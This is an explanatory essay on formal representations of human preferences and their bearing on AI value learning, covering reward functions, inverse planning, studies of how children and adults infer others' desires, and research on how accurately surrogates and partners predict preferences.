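# Can human preferences be represented formally, and do we need them to be, when people infer them without a theory?

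## What would it mean to represent a person's preferences formally?

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another, such as coffee above tea or a quiet job above a well-paid one. A formal representation of preferences is a mathematical object, such as an ordering or a function, that encodes those rankings and has definite rules for its use. Economists and decision theorists have built such objects since the early twentieth century. Researchers in artificial intelligence later borrowed them, partly to give machines goals and partly to let machines learn what people want by watching what they do. This learning matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values.

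Most people have never learned this mathematics, yet they constantly work out what others want. For example, a host who sees a guest glance at the clock might offer to call a taxi. Some researchers hold that alignment still needs an explicit theory of preference, while others take this everyday skill as a sign that it does not.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot single out what a person wants, and argued that favouring simple explanations does not help. This result applies to human observers as well as machines. Yet, as they noted at the end of the paper, humans "routinely make judgments about the preferences and irrationality of others", and one person's judgements often match another's. Their explanation is that people must share what they call normative assumptions about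 what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which observation cannot supply.

Armstrong later took up this objection in *Is my result wrong*, where he imagines someone replying that she can estimate what another person wants by watching him, that he often agrees with her estimate, and that she can use it to predict what he does next. He accepts nearly all of this, but argues that the step from behaviour to preferences works only given the assumptions that humans share. *Humans interpreting humans* gives examples of how ordinary these shared judgements are. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, he is probably angry with you, and he would probably say so too. If somebody is drunk, he is worse than usual at carrying out long-term plans, which is a judgement about his rationality and not about his wants.

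### Ana and the doughnuts

Ana, a fictional office worker, takes a doughnut when a colleague passes round a box. She has also asked her flatmate to keep doughnuts out of the flat. Most observers who know both facts would say that Ana wants to eat fewer doughnuts but gives in to temptation when one is in front of her.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) tested a close parallel in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They drew characters walking across a grid map to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that keeps her away from the shop. The 120 subjects in the first experiment had already seen two outings that suggested a preference for the café. They gave their highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided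 it.

A second experiment left out the earlier outings and did not tell subjects whether the walker knew which places were open. The 71 subjects wrote their own explanations, which now cited false beliefs (he didn't know there was a nearer doughnut shop) and plain preference (he likes this shop better) more often than temptation. In a third experiment, 50 subjects saw one character choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, and 54% inferred that the character preferred the café. The reported margin is 7 points, so an even split remains possible.

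So the claim about "most observers" holds only for observers who know about Ana's request to her flatmate, which serves the same purpose here as the earlier outings. An observer who saw only the office would reasonably conclude that Ana likes doughnuts.

### From a ranking to numbers

The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* gives a simple example of a preference ordering, in which coffee ranks above orange juice and orange juice above tea. Even this short ranking is more useful than the goal "get coffee", because it also shows that orange juice is the next choice if the coffee has run out.

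The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out two conditions that a ranking must meet to be turned into numbers. It must be complete, meaning that for any two options, the person ranks one above the other or holds them equal. It must also be transitive, meaning that if she holds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she holds A at least as good as C. For a finite list of options, these two conditions are enough. We can give each option a number by counting the options on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. If she prefers coffee to juice and juice to tea, coffee gets 3, juice 2 and tea 1. The result is a utility function, which gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers.

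The numbers 300, 2 and 1 would work just as well because they keep the same order, so the 3 does not mean that coffee brings three times the pleasure of tea. Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early 1900s that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. After that, economists treated the ranking as basic and the numbers as a way of writing it down.

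To measure how much a person prefers one thing to another, theorists ask about gambles. Suppose our customer is indifferent between juice for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of tea. If we assign coffee a value of 1 and tea a value of 0, juice has a value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. We can then meaningfully say that the gap between coffee and juice is smaller than the gap between juice and tea. This comparison depends on further assumptions about how people treat risk, and real people may not satisfy them, or even completeness and transitivity.

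Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, uses a more fine-grained counterpart. A reward function R gives a number to each pair of a state (the situation a person is in) and an action. The utility of a whole stretch of behaviour is then the sum of the rewards along the way:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

A formal representation of Ana's preferences assigns one number to taking the doughnut when a colleague offers it, another to declining it, and so on for every situation. A policy describes what a person does in every situation. In a toy world with only two situations, Ana's policy is to take the doughnut at the office and not ask for one when her flatmate goes shopping.

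Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for the process, rational or not, that turns what a person wants into what she does. They write it as a function p, so that p(R) = π, where R is her reward function and π is her policy. The planner includes all of her good sense and biases.

Impatience is a good example of what a planner can represent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes it on the podcast AXRP (2020). Today he might prefer two chocolates in thirty-one days to one chocolate in thirty, but after thirty days he may want the one chocolate right away. Evans and colleagues give a version with money. Suppose the planner divides each reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. Today, $100 in 30 days counts as 100/31, about 3.23, and $110 in 31 days counts as 110/32, about 3.44, so the person plans to wait. On day 30, the $100 counts in full while the $110 counts as 110/2,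 or 55, so she takes the $100. Her reward for a dollar stays the same throughout, so the reversal comes entirely from the planner.

The usual reading of Ana also combines a reward function that favours fewer doughnuts with a planner that gives too much weight to whatever is within reach. But she might instead enjoy doughnuts at work, dislike having them at home, and plan flawlessly. Both pairs of reward function and planner produce the same two-entry policy, though hardly anyone who hears the story thinks of the second.

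### Preferences, choices, welfare and morals

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a preference, in the mathematical sense, is just an ordering of two options, and that people interpret it in at least three ways: as a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement. Ana is disposed to take the doughnut and likes the taste, but she judges that she would do better without it. Observers who say that she "wants" fewer doughnuts are talking about the judgement.

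In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not follow him that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives good reasons not to. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A student choosing a degree, for example, acts on guesses about where it will lead. People also have preferences they never get to act on, such as which lottery prize they would rather win. In another example, a dinner guest named Erna politely refuses the last apple in the basket but takes the apple when there is also an orange. If her choices defined her preferences, she would prefer taking nothing to taking the apple, and also the reverse.

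Welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for her, also differs from preference. Ana may be mistaken about what doughnuts do to her health, in which case getting what she prefers does her no good. People also have preferences about things that don't affect their own lives, like the fate of a prisoner in a distant country. Some philosophers define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, but they usually want to exclude misinformed preferences first, and it is hard to say which ones would remain.

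Moral values also differ from preferences in that a preference always belongs to someone, whereas the claim that one outcome is simply better than another does not. A spiteful preference has the same mathematical form as a kind one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. Concepts such as health, beauty and humour are "thick" because applying them both describes a thing and evaluates it. Ana's ranking of no doughnut above a doughnut has the same formal representation whether her reason is her health, her budget or a promise to her sister. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this as a serious loss, since one would need her reasons to extend her preferences to new options in a way she would endorse.

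### Four questions

The question of whether preferences have a formal representation, and whether anybody needs it, runs several issues together:

1. Does a compact formal object exist that describes what a person wants?
2. Can anyone formalise the inference by which people get from conduct to preferences?
3. Must somebody possess that formalism in order to build an aligned AI?
4. What does the untaught human skill show about the other three?

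These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers. A function might describe Ana's preferences perfectly even if nobody could work it out from her conduct. Or a program might reproduce every judgment her friends would make about her preferences, even if those judgments fit no single ordering. A comment on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a post about extracting preferences, relies on this distinction. It suggests that if observation cannot identify a person's raw preferences, one could still study how humans infer each other's preferences and try to learn that process.

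Whether an aligned AI needs the formalism is a separate question. Parents raise children who read other people well without teaching them a theory. Engineers might produce a machine with the same skill in much the same way, but they would then have to ask whether they could trust it without a theory to check it against. The skill shows that human brains can infer preferences in ordinary cases, but the brain's method may be too long to write down, and it may not work in extraordinary cases. Armstrong, in *Is my result wrong*, expects it to fail there.

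### What "nice" could mean

It is easy to describe Ana's preferences formally by brute force. We could list every pair of possible outcomes and note which one she ranks higher, or we could assign a utility of one to the exact sequence of actions she has taken in her life and zero to any other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss both kinds of construction and find them useless in practice, because the list is enormous and gives little guidance in a new choice, and the utility function explains nothing. A formal representation is interesting only if it is "nice" in the mathematician's loose sense.

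A nice formal representation of preferences should be compact, and compactness was always one of the attractions of reward functions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who helped found the study of how machines can infer rewards from behaviour, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. For example, a few lines may be enough to describe what a driver wants from a drive, even though her policy has to specify what she does in every configuration of traffic.

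The line also includes the word "transferable", which adds a separate requirement that the representation work in situations where nobody has seen the person act. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people care about much more than they can ever show through their actions, so an observer has to predict the rest from a limited sample. If Ana changes jobs and her new office has free croissants, a good representation of her preferences should already help predict whether she will want one.

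It is harder to say whether the representation should be consistent. One that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A can't guide a choice among the three. But people are not always consistent, as the chocolates show, so a consistent representation must either leave some of their behaviour unexplained or attribute the inconsistency to the planner, as most observers of Ana do without noticing.

Finally, the person described should be able to recognise herself. Armstrong and Mindermann use a similar test when they call a split into planner and reward "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. Ana would probably accept that she gives in to temptation, but she would be baffled to hear that she plans flawlessly and merely dislikes doughnuts at home. The test is not mathematical, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't expect it to be easy to formalise, noting that a formal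 definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the whole problem. Nor is the test perfectly stable. They cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values.

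## How do people work out what others want?

Psychologists call the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people "theory of mind", but they disagree about whether it involves anything like a theory. A colleague who knows about Ana's request to her flatmate, and who then sees Ana take a doughnut, might be applying general principles about how people behave. Or the colleague might be imagining how she would feel with the box in front of her.

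### Theory and simulation

According to the theory account, people have general knowledge about minds. They know that people try to get what they want, that they are pleased when they get it, and that a treat is harder to resist when it is close. An observer combines this knowledge with what she sees to infer what someone wants. This inference is tacit, meaning that she reaches the judgement reliably without being able to state the rule behind it.

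On the simulation account, she needs much less knowledge because she can try things out on her own mind. She imagines herself in Ana's position, lets her own decision-making respond, and attributes the result to Ana. An engineer does something similar by testing a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel instead of calculating the airflow. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff applied a related idea to infants in his "like me" hypothesis. Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021) describe it in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* as the idea that children come to understand other people by comparing them with themselves.

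The simulation and theory accounts both explain correct judgements, so the useful evidence comes mostly from mistakes. Self-centred errors seem to suggest simulation, but they fit both accounts. An observer may attribute her own tastes to everyone else because she simulates them and forgets to adjust for differences, or because she holds a crude theory that some foods are simply good and everybody wants them.

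A sharper test of whether people predict others by simulation or by theory uses quirks that people don't know they have. Suppose people ask a higher price for a mug once they own it, but are unaware of this. Someone who simulates owning the mug should arrive at the higher price because her own mind has the quirk, while someone who relies on a theory that omits it should predict too low a price. A wrong prediction still isn't decisive, since a person may simulate badly by imagining the scene too faintly.

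If learning how other people differ changes a child's predictions, she must be storing some general knowledge about people. The two accounts can also be combined. An observer might imagine herself in Ana's place, then correct the result with what she knows about people on diets.

### Broccoli and crackers

In the best-known experiment on how children learn about other people's tastes, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997, *Early Reasoning About Desires*) gave children aged 14 and 18 months a bowl of goldfish-shaped crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli. Of the children, 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted each food and showed about ten seconds of pleasure at one and disgust at the other. She showed pleasure at the crackers for half the children and at the broccoli for the other half. Then she held out her hand, palm up, midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

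The experimenter didn't indicate by gesture or words which food she meant, so a child could only work it out by remembering her earlier reactions. In the broccoli condition, the child also had to set aside his own taste. Among the children who handed something over in that condition, 87% of the 14-month-olds wrongly gave her crackers, compared with only 31% of the 18-month-olds. When her taste matched the children's, the two age groups did about equally well, with 72% and 76% correct.

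These percentages come from few of the 159 children in the final sample, because 68% of the younger group and 30% of the older group gave the experimenter no food. The 87% is seven children out of eight. Repacholi and Gopnik also split the 18-month-olds at the median age, about 18.3 months. In the broccoli condition, the older half was wrong 8% of the time and the younger half 50%, which is no better than guessing. So the finding that children can do this "at 18 months" depends on the older half.

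A child might also pass without thinking about desire, by offering whichever food had produced a smile and hoping for another. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that the younger children would presumably have liked another smile too, and that the disgusted face seemed to amuse the children more than the happy one.

About 80% of the 18-month-olds did not yet use any word for desire, such as "want", and the few who did were no better at the task. The children learned to use whatever they know about desire before they could talk about it.

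Other evidence puts the change later. Hoicka and colleagues asked parents whether their child understood that other people might like broccoli even if the child did not. From the answers, they estimate that half of children understand this by 28 to 29 months, though parents may notice the understanding only once a child can express it. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* describes research in which two-year-olds let their own desires guide their predictions of others' actions, and children acknowledged that desires are subjective only at around four. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) likewise describe two bodies of evidence that conflict on when children understand desire and preference. The ages are therefore quite uncertain and probably depend on how much a task demands besides the inference.

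### Can infants learn that tastes differ?

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) suggest in *The Child as Econometrician* that it is reasonable for a child with little evidence to start out assuming that everyone likes what he likes. They compare a simple hypothesis, that all people share a single set of preferences, with a more flexible one, that each person has their own.

The flexible hypothesis, that preferences differ between people, can fit almost any pattern of choices. It therefore gives a lower probability than the simple hypothesis, that everyone has the same preferences, to the pattern a child usually sees at home, where parents and siblings mostly like what he likes. Under the simple hypothesis, a few exceptions can be noise, but as they accumulate it explains the choices less well, and the flexible hypothesis becomes more probable. In simulations by Lucas and colleagues, this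 was enough to produce a shift from offering crackers to offering broccoli.

The explanation implies that showing younger infants more disagreement should speed up the shift. *Learning to reason about desires* (Doan, Denison and colleagues, 2015) tested this with infants aged 14 to 17 months. Of 55 infants, 15 passed a version of the broccoli test at the outset, 34 offered the wrong food and 6 offered nothing. The 40 who failed then watched two experimenters react to toys and foods. Half of these infants saw experimenters with opposite tastes, and half saw experimenters with the same tastes.

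Immediately after the training, 7 of the 20 infants in each group passed a new test. A day later, 15 of the 20 who had seen disagreement passed, compared with 7 of the 20 who had seen agreement. Doan and colleagues conclude that the infants replaced one theory of desire with a better one. The infants did not reliably remember which experimenter had liked which toy, which supports this conclusion because it suggests they learned something general about people. However, the experiment was small, and it is strange that the training had no effect until the next day. The result is also compatible with simulation if the infants learned when to stop using their own tastes as a guide.

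### Rare toys

The experimenter in the broccoli test showed a preference by making faces, but Ana's colleagues often have only her choices to go on. In *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) asked whether children could learn a person's preference just from what the person chose and what else was available.

Three- and four-year-olds watched a puppet called Squirrel look into a box of toys and take out five red discs. In one condition, the box held only red discs. In another, half the toys were red discs and half were blue flowers. In the last, 18% were red discs. The experimenter then put a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder in front of the child and asked for the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice with different sets of toys.

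| Share of the chosen toy in the box | Average number of times children picked it (out of 2) | Probability of drawing five in a row blindly from a large box |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.29 | about 0.03 |
| 18% | 1.67 | about 0.0002 |

Squirrel did the same thing in every condition, so the children must have been responding to the contents of the box. This makes sense because five discs taken from a box of red discs have to be red, whereas drawing five red discs by accident when they are rare would happen about once in 5,300 attempts (last column).

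Guessing among three toys would give an average of 0.67, so the children leaned slightly towards the red disc even when Squirrel had nothing else to take. Lucas and colleagues note that this difference could be due to chance. Or the children may have thought Squirrel was free to take nothing, in which case his taking any disc would be weak evidence that he liked discs.

Younger children seem to use the same clue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes an experiment by the same researchers with children aged 18 to 24 months. An adult took five toys of one kind from a box and played with them happily. Toys of that kind made up either 18% or 82% of the box's contents. The toddlers inferred a preference only when the toys were scarce.

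Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues found in *When Choices Are Not Personal* that when a single person made such a choice, preschoolers took it to indicate only that person's preference.

### Effort

An observer can also learn how much someone wants a thing from the trouble she takes to get it. Accepting a doughnut from a box that comes past your desk takes no effort. If Ana had crossed town in the rain to buy one, her colleagues would think she liked doughnuts much more.

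Infants appear to reason this way in their first year, according to an experiment that Shari Liu and colleagues published in 2017. Ten-month-olds watched an animated character reach two targets equally often, but the character had to work harder to reach one of them. Depending on the version, it had to clear a higher wall, climb a steeper slope or jump a wider gap. The character then chose freely between the targets. The infants looked longer when it chose the target it had worked less hard for, which Liu and colleagues took to mean that the infants had expected it to choose the other one.

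Researchers have used looking time in this way for decades. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* describes an earlier study by Amanda Woodward, in which infants of five and nine months repeatedly saw a hand reach for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old location for the other toy than when it reached to the new location for the same toy. The effect was weaker at five months, and it did not appear when a mechanical grasping device replaced the hand.

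Researchers disagree about whether such infants are thinking about minds at all. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) argues that one-year-olds explain actions by their results, and later build explanations in terms of mental states on top of these. It illustrates the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" gives only the result of the action, while "it wanted to be on the other side" refers to the chicken's mental state.

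Infant research has also had trouble with replication. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to reproduce three published tests of theory of mind in very young children, and fully reproduced one. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds with the original materials from a well-known study of false belief, and found no sign that the children anticipated what the person would do. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated a study in which infants had reached for a helpful character over an unhelpful one. In the repeat, 16 of 32 infants reached for the helpful character.

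None of these failures involved the broccoli, Squirrel or effort experiments. But Liu's experiment also has to infer what infants expect from where they look, which is difficult, and the broccoli result depends on small groups. I put more weight on the preschool findings, where children gave an explicit answer and the effect grew steadily as the toy became rarer.

### Inverse planning, step by step

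With Squirrel's red discs, the jumping character and Ana's doughnut, the observer in each case asks which desires would make the actions sensible. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, because planning goes from desires to actions and the observer reasons from actions back to desires. The usual mathematical version has three parts.

The first is a prior, the probability an observer assigns to each possible desire before seeing anything. Most people like crackers, for example, so a stranger probably does too.

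Next comes a choice rule, which gives the probability of each action for a person with given desires. The simplest rule would be that people always take the option with the highest utility, but then a single slip would rule out the correct hypothesis for good. The standard rule is therefore noisy. The probability of choosing an option rises with the exponential of its utility:

P(choose i) = e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + … + e^(uₙ))

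With two options, only the difference between their utilities matters. If the difference is 0, the person picks each with probability 0.5. If it is 1, she picks the better option with probability 0.73. If it is 2, the probability is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and if it is 4, about 0.98. Many versions multiply the utilities by a number α, which sets how reliably the person follows her preferences. When α is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows, the probability that she picks the better option approaches 1.

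Choices can also look noisy because the observer cannot see some of the features the chooser cares about. Lucas and colleagues explain that the same formula describes people who always take the option they value most, if these hidden features have a particular statistical distribution. Economists have long used models of this family to predict which cars, telephone services and refrigerators people will buy.

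The last ingredient is Bayes' rule, which combines the other two:

P(desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | desires) × P(desires)

The observer starts with how plausible a hypothesis about someone's desires was before she acted, and multiplies that by how likely her actions would be if the hypothesis were true. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the observer divides each result by the total, so that they add up to one.

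### Ana in numbers

Suppose an observer considers three explanations of Ana's behaviour and finds them equally likely at first. Ana might like doughnuts and plan well. She might prefer to look after her health and plan well. Or she might prefer her health but be short-sighted at the office, where she acts as if the doughnut were better. Suppose also that the option she favours in each situation is ahead by 2 units of utility, so she takes it with probability 0.88 and the other with probability 0.12.

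| Explanation | Takes the doughnut at work | Asks for none at home | Both | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes doughnuts, plans well | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 11% |
| Prefers health, plans well | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 11% |
| Prefers health, short-sighted at work | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.776 | 79% |

The probabilities in the "Both" column add up to about 0.986, and 0.776 divided by that is about 0.79. Each of the first two explanations makes one of Ana's actions unlikely, while the third makes both likely.

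An observer who saw only the doughnut at work would assign a probability of 47% to the explanation that Ana likes doughnuts, 47% to the explanation that she is short-sighted, and 6% to the remaining one. The request to the flatmate separates the two leading explanations.

The result also depends on how reliably people follow their preferences. The third explanation ends up at 58% if the utility difference is 1 and at 96% if it is 4. The prior also matters. If the observer initially gives short-sightedness only a 10% chance and each of the other explanations 45%, the probability of short-sightedness rises to about 45%.

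The table leaves out the explanation that the person plans flawlessly and merely dislikes having doughnuts at home. It would also score 0.88 twice. If the observer initially found it as plausible as the others, it would tie with short-sightedness at 44% each. Observers who never consider it are in effect giving it a very low prior, which the two observations don't justify.

### Temptation and false belief

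Evans and colleagues built a much larger version of this calculation for the walkers Alice and Beth, who pass or avoid a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café. Their program calculated how likely the observed walk was under each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs about which places were open, and levels of impatience and randomness in choosing.

The program also distinguished two kinds of impatient planner. A "naive" planner doesn't foresee that she will change her mind near a temptation, so she takes the route past the doughnut shop and ends up going in. A "sophisticated" planner foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Ana's request to her flatmate resembles the longer route, since both remove a temptation in advance.

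On the assumption that Alice knew which places were open, the program could explain her walk in two ways. Either she chose almost at random, or she was naive and liked the café more than doughnuts, but not too much more. In a simplified example of the second explanation, a doughnut is worth 10, the shop is four steps from the start, and the café is two steps beyond it. Alice divides each reward by 1 plus the number of steps to reach it. At the start, the doughnut counts as 10/5, or 2, and the café's value is divided by 7, so the café counts for more only if it is worth over 14. At the shop door, the doughnut counts as the full 10 and the café's value is divided by 3, so she goes in for a doughnut only if the café is worth less than 30. Temptation therefore explains her walk only if the café is worth between 14 and 30.

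An explanation that works only for a narrow range of values makes the observed walk less likely overall, so it needs other evidence to support it. This helps to explain why subjects who knew nothing of earlier outings mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or plain preference. The program ranked the explanations similarly.

For the character who chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, the program gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, close to the 54% of subjects who thought so. A program that didn't model impatience inferred that he preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise. The subjects' near-even split is evidence against the idea that people simply count someone's choices, though it doesn't show that they reliably look past what someone chose most often.

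### How well do the models match people's judgements?

In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum compared inverse planning with adults' judgements in more detail. They showed people animations of a character moving through a simple maze and asked which of several marked goals it was heading for. An inverse planning model that allowed the character to change goals along the way matched people's running judgements better than one that fixed the goal from the start.

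In 2017 Baker and colleagues modelled beliefs as well as desires. Their subjects watched a student looking for lunch among food trucks, one of which might be parked out of sight behind a building. In one scene the student walks past the first truck, looks round the corner, sees the second and goes back to the first. People conclude that he was hoping for a third truck that isn't there. The model's inference was the same, and across many scenes its output matched people's ratings of what the student wanted more closely than it matched their ratings of what he believed.

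Also in 2017, Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp studied choices directly, without the walking. Participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. A model produced a similar ranking by assuming that people are more likely to choose options they like more, and working backward from choices to preferences.

Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed that all of these judgements come from a "naive utility calculus". People assume that others weigh the rewards of an action against its costs and choose whatever leaves them best off. This assumption explains why the doughnut from across town is better evidence than the one from the box, and why an observer learns little from someone refusing a doughnut if the box was at the other end of the building.

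Lucas and colleagues' model closely matched the responses of the preschoolers who watched Squirrel. It had one adjustable parameter, which had little influence on the result. They also applied the model to experiments by Christine Fawcett and Lori Markson, in which two-year-olds met two adults, one of whom shared their taste in toys. Each adult then looked at a hidden object and called it her favourite. Children relied more on the like-minded adult's opinion when the hidden object was another toy than when it was something different, such as food. The model predicted this pattern because it represents a preference as a liking for features that similar objects share, but the children's choices were more extreme than it predicted.

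### What does a good fit show?

A model can predict people's judgements without describing how they reach them. In Ana's case, a much cruder method picks the same explanation. An observer could give each explanation one point for every observation it makes likely, without using any probabilities or exponentials. Short-sightedness would score two points and the others one each.

Researchers can separate the two methods only in cases where the strength of the evidence varies, as it does with Squirrel's toys. Checking only whether a choice fits a preference for red discs gives the same answer for every box, but the children's answers changed with the proportion of red discs. They were probably not using a pure counting rule, then, but they could still have used a rule of thumb such as "people like the rare things they pick", which would rank the boxes in much the same order.

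An average can also match a program's output when no individual's judgment does. The program of Evans and colleagues was 59% confident that the character preferred the café, but the 54% was a share of people, each of whom gave one answer. That percentage would be the same if every subject was about as unsure as the program, or if about half noticed the temptation and felt certain of one answer while the rest counted the visits and felt equally certain of the other.

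The calculations are another reason for doubt. Evans and colleagues had their program go through every combination on a grid of possible values, which people probably don't do when they glance at a colleague by the doughnut box. People might instead think of two or three explanations and compare them roughly, which would often give similar answers. Lucas and colleagues claim only that their model describes what a child could rationally infer, and they treat systematic departures from it as clues to how children actually learn.

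A good fit also doesn't settle the dispute between theory and simulation, because the equations are the same on both accounts. The observer might get the formula's choice rule from general knowledge about how people behave, as the theory account holds, or by applying her own decision-making to an imagined situation.

These comparisons measure agreement between a model and human judges, and both could be wrong about what the person wants. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for alternatives to using human judgements as the standard. Their own experiments had no other standard, because Alice and Beth are fictional characters drawn on a map.

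## How often do people get each other's preferences right?

When Ana's colleagues conclude that she wants to eat fewer doughnuts, they could be right in several senses. They might all agree. Their conclusion might help them predict what she does next, such as whether she joins the office diet club. Or Ana might accept their conclusion as true.

Agreement between observers is the weakest evidence, because observers who share a mistaken assumption will agree on a mistaken conclusion. Successful prediction is better evidence, but people can predict what Ana will do without knowing what she wants. A colleague who has noticed only that she takes a doughnut every Friday can predict what she'll do next Friday as well as someone who knows about her request to the flatmate. Ana's own endorsement comes closest to what people usually mean by getting her preferences right, although she might be mistaken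 about herself or say yes to be polite.

The comparisons between inverse planning programs and human judges measured only agreement. Most research on accuracy uses a version of endorsement instead. A person states what she would choose or how much she likes something, someone else predicts her answers without seeing them, and the researchers count the matches. She never sees the predictions, so she can't go along with them out of politeness. But a match shows only that the other person can predict her answers, and she might still reject his account of why she gave them.

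### Choosing for a patient

Doctors ask relatives to make this kind of prediction when a patient is too ill to communicate. The relative, known as a surrogate, must try to choose the treatment the patient would have chosen. Nobody can find out what the patient wants at that moment, so researchers ask about imaginary illnesses instead. In one scenario, quoted in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. The patient says whether she would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation in that condition, and the surrogate separately predicts her answer.

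*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that used this method, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to the summary in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law.

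Getting 68% of such yes-or-no questions right is better than the roughly 50% expected from a coin toss, but a coin toss is a poor comparison if most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after a stroke. Their surrogates predicted 192 of the answers (96%) correctly. However, 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting that every patient would want it would have been more accurate.

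Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes. If their answers were independent, they would still agree with probability 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Observed agreement was 0.96, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Another scenario offered a place in an adaptive clinical trial, and half of the surrogates predicted that the patient would accept. Kappa was −0.02, so knowing the patient gave surrogates no measurable advantage on this question, which had no obvious answer.

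Accuracy also varies widely between groups and questions. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collects results that range from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. Among African-American dialysis patients, only 35% of surrogates agreed with the patient about the goals of end-of-life care, and 60% were unsure how the patient would feel about continuing life support.

Some of these mismatches may occur even when the surrogate knows what the patient wants. In one survey of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, 78% said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A daughter might know that her father would refuse a ventilator and still ask for one because she thinks it would be better for him.

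### What partners know about each other's tastes

Romantic partners have more chances to learn about each other than almost anyone else. In *Older but not wiser*, Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010) asked both partners in 58 couples to rate 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs from 1 to 4, and then to predict each other's ratings. They chose uncommon items, such as a camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that partners couldn't just remember the answer.

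| Way of predicting a person's rating | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Guess at random | 25% |
| Give one's own rating | 34.5% |
| Give the most common rating for the item | 39.9% |
| Partners' actual predictions | 40.2% |
| Repeat the rating the person gave six to eight weeks earlier | 53.1% |

Partners easily beat random guessing, but they did no better than a rule that predicts the most common rating for everyone. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the rule uses all the participants' ratings, which no partner had seen. The younger participants did know something about their partners as individuals. They guessed their own partner's ratings correctly 42% of the time, compared with 33% when they guessed the most common rating among people of their partner's age and sex.

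The last row suggests that some of the errors were unavoidable. If people match only about half of their own earlier ratings, even a partner who knew those ratings exactly would often be wrong. Participants still estimated that they had predicted 62% of their partner's ratings correctly, which is higher than the rate at which people matched their own earlier ratings.

Partners were right about 46% of the foods, 42% of the films and 33% of the kitchens. Scheibehenne and colleagues think partners did best on food because it matters more in daily life, which gives them more reason and opportunity to learn about it. Earlier studies they summarise show a similar pattern in the correlation between predicted and actual preferences, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.57 for couples predicting each other's liking for activities such as going to a bar, 0.44 for college roommates, 0.27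 for spouses predicting reactions to new product ideas, and 0.08 for people predicting the tastes of the average American consumer.

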